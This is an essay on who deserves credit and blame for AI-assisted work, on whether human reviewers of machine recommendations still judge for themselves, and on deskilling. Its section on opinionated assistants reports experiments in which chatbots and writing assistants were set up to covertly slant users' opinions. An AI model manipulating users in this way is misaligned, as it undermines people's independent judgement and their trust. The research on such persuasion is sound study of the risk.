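Medical journals try to make sure that the people credited for a paper can also be blamed for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to answer for all of it. Someone who meets all four conditions deserves the credit or blame the paper receives.

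A rule like this leaves many generated texts without an author. That is fine as long as only credit is at stake, because an essay can exist without anyone deserving praise for it. But if blame also depended on authorship, Robin could escape it by pointing out that the language model did the writing, and this excuse would get better the more Robin left to the model.

It seems better to separate credit for a work from responsibility for its effects. People should get credit in proportion to what they skilfully contributed, and whoever carelessly released the work should get the blame. Reagan can then be fully responsible for the Berlin speech while Robinson gets the credit for the phrasing. The word "author" can mean the person who deserves the credit or the person who is responsible, and much of the argument about AI comes from people using it for both.

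### How people assign authorship

Ordinary people's judgements are about as divided as the theories. The philosopher Paul Formosa and colleagues (2025) asked 602 people about a writer who receives help with a short novel. The six versions of the scenario varied the amount of help (low, medium or high) and whether it came from a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how far participants regarded the writer as the novel's author and creator and as responsible for it, but the source of the help made no difference.

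Participants did, however, give a human assistant more authorship than an AI that had provided the same help. The writer lost the same amount of authorship in either case, so if authorship is a fixed total, some of it went to nobody when the helper was an AI. Participants also thought it more important to disclose help from a person than help from an AI. That makes more sense if the purpose of disclosure is to be fair to the helper than if it is to inform readers.

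In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied how people sign texts themselves, rather than how they judge a fictional writer. They had 30 people prepare four postcards from New York and publish them on a website. Participants wrote one card themselves, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the other three. They could change up to 30 words of one generated card, chose another from a set of three, and had to accept the last unchanged. They mostly thought that the generated texts should belong to the AI. Yet when they filled in a blank author field, no more than 7 of the 30 mentioned the AI on any of the cards.

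This is the AI ghostwriter effect, and it depends heavily on the form people fill in. In a second study, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people a menu of possible authors that included the AI, and 71 people named it. When the same people believed that a person called Sasha had written the card, 79 named a human ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues call the difference highly significant, but the test statistic they report is larger than those two counts allow, so it is safer not to rely on the test.

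A signature on a postcard also shows who is sending the greetings, even if someone else wrote them. So the participants may have been less inconsistent than the name of the effect suggests. They could deny that the text was theirs and still truthfully sign as its sender, much as Reagan could with a speech.

In the first study, participants felt more in control when they could edit 30 words than when they had to accept a card unchanged. Choosing one card from three gave them no detectably greater sense of control than accepting the only one offered. Three is far fewer than the illustrator's 120, but the result suggests that people feel the difference between choosing a work and changing it.

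### A proof signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem and credited it to its model Claude. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, "5 pages against a century of research").

The problem concerns linear operators, which move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, keeps every point of its axis on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, a space with infinitely many directions where lengths and angles make sense) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

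Since the 1980s, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger has listed a computer as a co-author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. But Zeilberger did much of the thinking, as did Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken when they used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. For the recent claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, however, an internal Claude model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

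The people involved in the proof could not have determined the result in advance, or even intended it in much detail. They presumably wanted an answer but did not know whether it would be yes or no, whereas Isabella d'Este knew what she wanted in her picture. They endorsed the proof and can answer for it, but if that were enough for authorship, the referee who approves a paper and the journal that publishes it would also be among its authors.

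A signature does not reliably show who did what. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced he had solved another famous problem with Claude's help. The two announcements may differ because of how much the people contributed, or only because of what the company and its staff thought proper.

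Mathematics also weakens the argument that a text needs somebody to stand behind it. Anthropic released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Go Check Yourself ran it through three separate checkers. Readers can rely on those checks without trusting Claude or Anthropic, so Plato's complaint has less force against writing of this kind.

Yet a checker only confirms that the conclusion follows. Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. Go Check Yourself confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not the wider class of Banach spaces, for which Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples in the 1980s. A machine could help with this comparison, but the statement would still have to match what people meant by the question.

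A checker also does not detect borrowed ideas. In October 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo's complaint about some other examples that Claude had found. The examples exploited work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun, which people learned only because someone reverse-engineered them. In June, 16 researchers had already published the Leiden Declaration, which urges mathematicians to set rules on attribution, according to Fortune (2026). People who release a machine's proof can reasonably be expected to look for borrowed ideas, and they deserve blame if they don't.

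Explaining a proof is another task, and both people and models now do it. Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough of Claude's construction and is its author on any of the four views. But after an earlier result connected with the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic (2026) released Claude's own explanation of how it had reached that result, and Claude later revised the paper to make the proof clearer. A model can therefore give reasons, which is part of what answerability requires, but it has nothing to lose if it is wrong. Claude's proof contradicts a 2023 preprint by Enflo, which argues for the opposite answer in Hilbert spaces. Enflo has a reputation at stake in defending or withdrawing that argument, whereas a mistake in Claude's paper would have embarrassed Anthropic.

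The researchers who confirmed the proof are in much the same position as Robin. They would have deserved blame for releasing a careless error, and they deserve credit for reading carefully, but not for the construction. The mathematicians who first posed the problem deserve more admiration, because posing a question that stays interesting for decades is an achievement in itself. Someone who only types that question into a machine has contributed less to the proof than Isabella d'Este did to the painting she commissioned.

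## Whether people who approve machine output still judge for themselves

A signature on a loan decision, a scan report or a strike order is supposed to mean that a person considered the case. Organisations seldom know whether that happened. They usually know how often people approved the machine's recommendations, but very little about how anyone reached a decision can be learned from that record.

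### Why agreement is not deference

Reviewers defer to a machine when they accept an answer because the machine gave it, but not when they work through the file and reach the same answer themselves. The loan officer's 99 per cent approval rate could result from either.

Even when a machine is wrong, a person's agreement with it may not show whether they judged for themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses both with and without an AI model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final answer matched the model's. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong. The other 81 don't prove that the pathologists judged independently, because one who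 copied the model in a hard case would leave the same record as one who made the mistake unaided.

Some researchers still measure automation bias by how often people agree with an AI's recommendations, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) did in an experiment on parole decisions. Agreement rates can reveal a difference between two groups who see the same recommendations, but they can't show that either group deferred too much.

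A bank would learn more by planting known errors in the queue, because deferring and judging would then lead to different results. But a low catch rate would not prove that the officer had deferred, since the officer might have made the same mistakes alone.

A bank could test whether its officers still judge for themselves by having them record their own answer before they see the machine's. Anyone who then changes a right answer to a wrong one has plainly deferred to the machine. But officers who must write down an answer have to read the file, so the test may not show how they normally work. The bank would do best to also plant errors in the ordinary queue, and to ask for recorded answers only on a random sample of cases.

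*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue and then saw an AI's estimate. The important threshold was 25 per cent. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected an error 29 times and abandoned a right answer 38 times.

The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent (38 out of 560). That understates the danger, because the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right. A hospital would want to know how often experts abandon a correct judgment for wrong advice, and that rate must be higher. Time pressure did not change the 7 per cent rate but seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

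### When review adds mistakes

A reviewer who does judge may still fail to improve the results. Suppose a machine makes recommendations on 1,000 loan files, and the reviewer corrects 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly overrides 2 per cent of its correct answers. If the machine is wrong on fewer than 48 files, the reviewer will, on average, add more errors than they remove.

| How often the machine is right | Errors before review | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
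|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

Reviewing the machine's output removes only one error when the machine is 95 per cent accurate. The same reviewer makes the results worse when the machine is 99 per cent accurate, with more than twice as many mistakes as if everything had been approved unread.

If *e* is the machine's error rate, this reviewer helps when 0.4*e* is greater than 0.02(1 − *e*), or when the machine is wrong more than about 4.8 per cent of the time. With the machine that is 99 per cent accurate, a reviewer who catches four of the ten errors helps only if they change fewer than four of the 990 correct answers to wrong ones.

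The example also shows how little an override rate reveals. With the 95 per cent machine, the reviewer overrides 39 files. Someone who overrode 39 files at random would have the same override rate, but would correct about 2 errors and add 37, leaving 85 errors instead of the reviewer's 49.

The table weights all mistakes equally, but a reviewer who catches only the gravest errors may be worth having even if the total number of errors rises. This is the best argument for Amoroso and Tamburrini's fail-safe actor, who is there to catch errors such as a machine mistaking a school bus for an ostrich. The table also holds the reviewer's habits fixed as the machine improves. In practice, people probably check less carefully when errors are rare, but they may also stop overriding correct answers. If the machine is very accurate, growing deference could therefore improve the results while leaving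 less and less of the decision to the person.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where people acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems failed to flag (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

Long before the current models, software that marked suspicious areas on scans sometimes made radiologists miss cancers they had caught without it, according to the short history of such experiments in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

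The best-known experiment is by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

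These large falls come from comparing bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Also, no hospital would knowingly buy a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals that included a comparison with unaided work. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

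Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group and gave the other group error-free suggestions. About 70 per cent chose to consult it, and those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) gives the drop in accuracy as 14 percentage points. In an earlier trial by the same research programme, AI training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points, so training evidently helps doctors use good advice more than it protects them from bad advice.

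Incentives also affect how closely people check machine output. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant whose accuracy the experimenters secretly varied. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. In one experiment, incentives to answer correctly raised the share of faulty answers that people rejected from 20 to 42 per cent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. So some of the surrender was a choice not to make the effort, but people still accepted more than half of the faulty answers when they had an incentive to catch them.

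Experiments with online workers are a poor guide to how people behave in their jobs, though. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had used experts on tasks from their own work, and where such studies did find bias, it was much weaker. This is reassuring for hospitals, but less clearly so for a bank where an expert officer has 200 files to sign and perhaps a bonus for speed.

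People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from West Point, the American military academy, with one from the general public. Incorrect advice misled people in 9.0 per cent of responses in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. In both, people rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not cover problems that a system fails to flag, so it may understate automation bias. Still, it suggests that the errors reviewers introduce deserve as much attention as the errors they miss.

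*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining a recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. AI advice may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. At a bank, "I don't know" is often the right answer because it sends a difficult file to a colleague with more time.

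### Whether people and machines do better together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test one hope behind human review, that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. People with AI generally did better than people alone. But on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary).

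People and AI working together tended to beat either one alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to worsen the results when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, so an illustrator may gain more from working with a machine than a loan officer does.

This makes sense if the person's task is to know when to trust the machine and when to trust their own judgment. A reviewer who is better than the machine at the task can usually tell when its answer is silly. One who is worse at the task is probably also worse at spotting the machine's mistakes.

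Trials with doctors since then have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reviews several. In one, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a later trial, it modestly improved their decisions about patients' care. Other work found larger benefits when doctors had training or when the software was built into a collaborative workflow. How much doctors benefit from a capable model therefore seems to depend partly on how they work with it.

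*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in ordinary clinics that found no sign of doctors copying the machine. Some specialists received a chatbot's report about the patient. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had received no report. They consider this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the reports' content. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but it would look the same if the specialists had barely read the reports, and the comparison would not detect a few cases of deference.

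Meanwhile, machines are beginning to outperform people on some of these tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients. In an early version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the diagnostician starts with a little information and must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate program supplies the findings. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors with different roles.

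Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was right on 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

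Suppose one of those physicians, with references, had reviewed the system's answers to the difficult cases. If their errors were independent, the system would be right and the physician wrong in about 53 per cent of cases (0.83 × 0.64), and the reverse would be true in about 6 per cent (0.17 × 0.36). When only one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times in ten, so a physician who overrode it at every disagreement would do a lot of harm. Their errors are probably not independent, since a case the system gets wrong is likely to be hard for the physician too, and that would make the physician's objections even less likely to be right.

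But the study compared the system with individual physicians, not with physicians who used it or with teams of specialists. It measured diagnoses in simulated cases, not patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. To measure deference, researchers would also need to know what the same physicians conclude after they see the system's answer.

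If the machine is usually better than the person, it may be wiser to give the person only the cases where the machine's output is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The software decides if the set has only one answer; otherwise, a person picks from the set. For some tasks, this works better than letting people choose freely. However, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some predictions from clinicians led them to miss more cases of disease, even though it reduced the harm overall.

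### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored.

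The strike may be among the worst examples that critics of human oversight could cite, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, and the reports do not settle the most important facts. Palantir denies that there is any evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

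Nobody has publicly established whether software or a person proposed the school as a target, who approved the strike, how long they looked at the file, or what the file contained. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this how much time anyone spent on the school, because many people can work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the targets before the war.

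The officials' explanations also suggest different failures. If an analyst had a recent picture of a playground and approved the target because the system recommended it, that would be automation bias. If the only picture was years old, even a careful analyst who distrusted the software might have approved the strike. If someone objected and a superior ignored them, the person who judged the target had no power to stop the strike. Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision could be true in all three cases.

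An inquiry could distinguish between these explanations using records of where the target came from, what the analysts saw, and anything each of them wrote before seeing the recommendation. The strike is a strong reason to ask for those records, but until they are public, it does not show how people behave when they review a machine's targets.

### When the machine changes the reviewer's mind

A machine's answer might override the reviewer's judgement, but a machine could also shape that judgement. The reviewer would then approve sincerely, after careful thought, and it might still be unclear whose decision it was.

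Philosophers have long studied such doubts through stories about manipulation. Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she loves her work. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight. Beth now works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of it. Someone who examined only their present minds could not tell which of them had been brainwashed, yet Mele thinks that Ann is living by her own values and Beth is not.

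Harry Frankfurt held the opposite view, that if people fully identify with what moves them, it doesn't matter how they came to be that way. None of us chose the influences that formed us, including, presumably, those that gave Ann her love of work.

Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists directly steer Plum's reasoning as he deliberates. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish, and in the fourth, ordinary causes led him to the same act. Plum can respond to reasons in every case. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case, that no step in the series makes a relevant difference, and that Plum is therefore not responsible in any of them. Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction that if an ordinary selfish killer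 is responsible, so is the Plum whom the neuroscientists steer.

Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory underlies the tracking condition, answer by requiring that the process behind an act be the person's own. For reviewers, it may be enough to make a more practical distinction between influences that present considerations relevant to the case and influences that work whether or not they are relevant. If software points out that an applicant missed three payments, the officer can check whether it's true and decide how much it matters. A score of 71 shown in green might make the officer read the whole file more kindly without realizing it. The officer can correct for the green number only after learning that it has an effect.

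On this view, a reviewer who is persuaded by a correct argument is still in control, even if the machine changes their mind quite often, as a well-informed colleague might.

### Opinionated assistants and covert persuasion

Experiments on writing show that a less visible influence is possible. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with the assistant wrote more in favour of its side, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards had moved the same way.

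Some of the words they wrote were the assistant's, so a change in the writing was to be expected. The change in their survey answers matters more, because they gave those without suggestions. In later experiments on subjects such as the death penalty, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts, and warning people about the bias did not prevent them. One explanation is that people take what they have just written as evidence of what they think. An officer who accepts a ready-made sentence explaining a refusal might come to believe it in the same way.

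These were single sessions on a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of weeks of ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave American voters a month to get used to it, then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

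A single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, which moved it by 0.034. When the effects are expressed as a vote on a payment of 1,500 dollars a month, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot's sentences about it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still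 only 0.068, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings did not change their views more.

A smaller experiment within the trial is more relevant to reviewers. Before the main period began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slanted machine can noticeably shift people's opinions when they discuss the subject it is slanted about.

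The loan officer is always in that situation, because the software makes a recommendation on the exact matter the officer has to decide, for each of 200 files a day. The small covert effect is therefore reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into recipes, but it is much weaker evidence about software that recommends decisions. Users in the trial also had a defence that the officer lacks, because the officer can't switch to another bank's software. Those with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

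The open conversation changed people's views much more, even though it left them free to resist. They rated their chatbot far more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn rated theirs, so knowing about an influence evidently does not cancel it. Whether these people lost any control depends on what changed their views. If the arguments were good, changing their minds was a sensible response. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants sound arguments and the other half equally fluent ones that rest on a false claim. If both halves changed their views equally, they would be responding to fluency.

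### What each view predicts

The views of control are mostly about what ought to count as human control, which experiments can't refute, but each also relies on assumptions about how reviewers behave that researchers can test.

Asaro and Human Rights Watch rely on people being able to decide each case under the right conditions, which are roughly the ones the law uses to identify a real review. They should expect an officer with ten minutes for each file to catch far more planted errors than one with 2.4 minutes, and to keep more right answers when given wrong advice. If longer reviews made little difference, they would be demanding a kind of decision that people can't reliably make. They could still defend that demand on grounds of dignity, but no longer as a way to catch mistakes.

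Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory gives less reason to worry about the officer, because it does not require a reviewer if the software already responds to the right reasons. Altering the facts in a file would test that responsiveness better than planting errors would.

Wood's distinction between extending and offloading a will implies that people who see a recommendation first will judge less for themselves than people who set the rules beforehand. *Stuck on Suggestions* and the radiology experiments support the claim about people who see a recommendation first, though the lung trial suggests the effect can be small. Nobody seems to have tested the claim about people who set the rules. A bank could do so by asking its directors to write down, before its software runs, how the software will treat fifty varied applicants. If most of their predictions were wrong, they would lack the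 foresight that Wood's kind of control requires.

Critics such as Green expect review to leave the number of errors about the same while shifting the blame to the reviewer. The worked example shows that this can happen with ordinary reviewers, but only a comparison with unreviewed decisions could establish that it actually does.

A single large trial could test most of these predictions. A bank would assign files at random to the software alone, to an officer alone, to an officer who sees the recommendation first, and to an officer who records a judgement before seeing it. The bank would plant errors in every group's files so that it knew the right answers. To tell a catch rate of 40 per cent from one of 60 per cent with reasonable confidence, each group of reviewed files would need about 100 errors. At 99 per cent accuracy, that takes 10,000 files, or 50 days' work for an officer who signs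 200 a day. The bank could shorten the trial by planting more errors, but reviewers who meet an error in every third file will probably be more alert than those who meet one in every hundred, as reviewers in banks and hospitals do.

The trial would also have to run for a long time, since the tenth piece of advice from an algorithm may not affect people as the first did. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for studies of people who receive such advice repeatedly. If officers caught fewer errors after a year, they might have come to trust the algorithm more or lost some of their skill.

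Planted errors would not work for the illustrator, because none of the 120 images is wrong. A mismatch between the chosen picture and a description the illustrator had written beforehand would not prove much either, since artists often change their minds when they see a sketch. A better test would borrow from the writing experiments. Researchers could give one group of illustrators a generator that always lights its subjects from the left, and another group one that always lights them from the right. After a month, they would take the generators away and ask everyone to draw a dog by hand. If the shadows fell on different sides in the two groups, the generators would have changed how the illustrators draw, probably without their knowing it.

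## Whether control requires the skill to do the work

A loan officer who has read accounts for twenty years may see within a minute that a refusal looks wrong. A successor who has never assessed an application without first seeing the machine's recommendation may be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, even with the same authority, file and time. How much this matters depends on whether people can control work they could not do themselves.

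### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that people cannot control work they lack the skill to do comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in which computers did the routine work and people took over when something went wrong.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. But operators who only watch get out of practice. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots repeatedly and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling. Operators usually take over after something has already gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left them with less.

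Knowledge fades in the same way. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never have the chance to develop.

Watching is no easier. Even a motivated person cannot watch for a rare fault for more than about half an hour, and people who have to log readings can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and more practice would not help.

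The argument also counts against letting the bank's software settle the easy applications and leaving the officer only the hard ones, because the officer would no longer see the ordinary cases that make an odd one stand out.

### Moral skill

Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, extends the worry to moral judgement. Machines once made the know-how of machinists and artisans less valuable, and Vallor thinks information technology such as automated weapons, new media and social robots could likewise weaken people's moral skills. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. A soldier who has never had to decide whether to spare an enemy may be badly prepared to overrule a machine about to fire on one.

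Vallor doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, since technology could also improve people's moral skills, but she believes market and cultural forces currently favour it. Hovd (2023) counters in *Tools of war and virtue* that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting individual character. For example, an army might move its targeting into software and so abolish the meeting where a lawyer used to object, even though the lawyer's conscience was as good as ever.

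Nobody seems to have measured moral deskilling directly. Humanising Machine Intelligence, a project at the Australian National University, treated it as an open question in a research proposal. The nearest experiment, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), was a training trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a large effect. The trial shows that a machine can help people practise a skill close to moral judgement instead of replacing the practice, though speaking with empathy is not the same as deciding well.

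### Losing a skill

People use "deskilling" for three things. An expert may lose a skill, a beginner may never acquire it, and either may replace it with a different skill.

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor draws a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date.

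*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) of those done without it in the three months afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

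The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, though, and the periods differed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with or without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

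Doctors who had the software on in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This was also below the original 28.4 per cent, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which may not account for every difference between the earlier and later patients.

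Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on. If they kept this habit on days without the software, they still had the skill but were not fully using it.

A Norwegian trial supports this milder interpretation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

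| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so any harm may wear off once doctors stop using it. Any such harm could still affect a hospital whose software suddenly fails, because its doctors would have been using it until then.

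The Norwegian result is weaker than it looks, however. The software did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Beginners might also be expected to improve over the roughly year and a half between the first and last phases, so unchanged performance could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, counted only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling in medicine. Experts may well lose skill this way, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

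### Never acquiring a skill

The evidence about beginners is stronger because it includes randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could have been chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill people need to check a machine's code. This may be because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with it.

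Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
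| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so those who were already better learners may have chosen to ask better questions. The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants had little reason to remember Trio afterwards. The experiment shows that people can finish a task without learning from it, but not that they would still lack the skill after a year in a job that required it.

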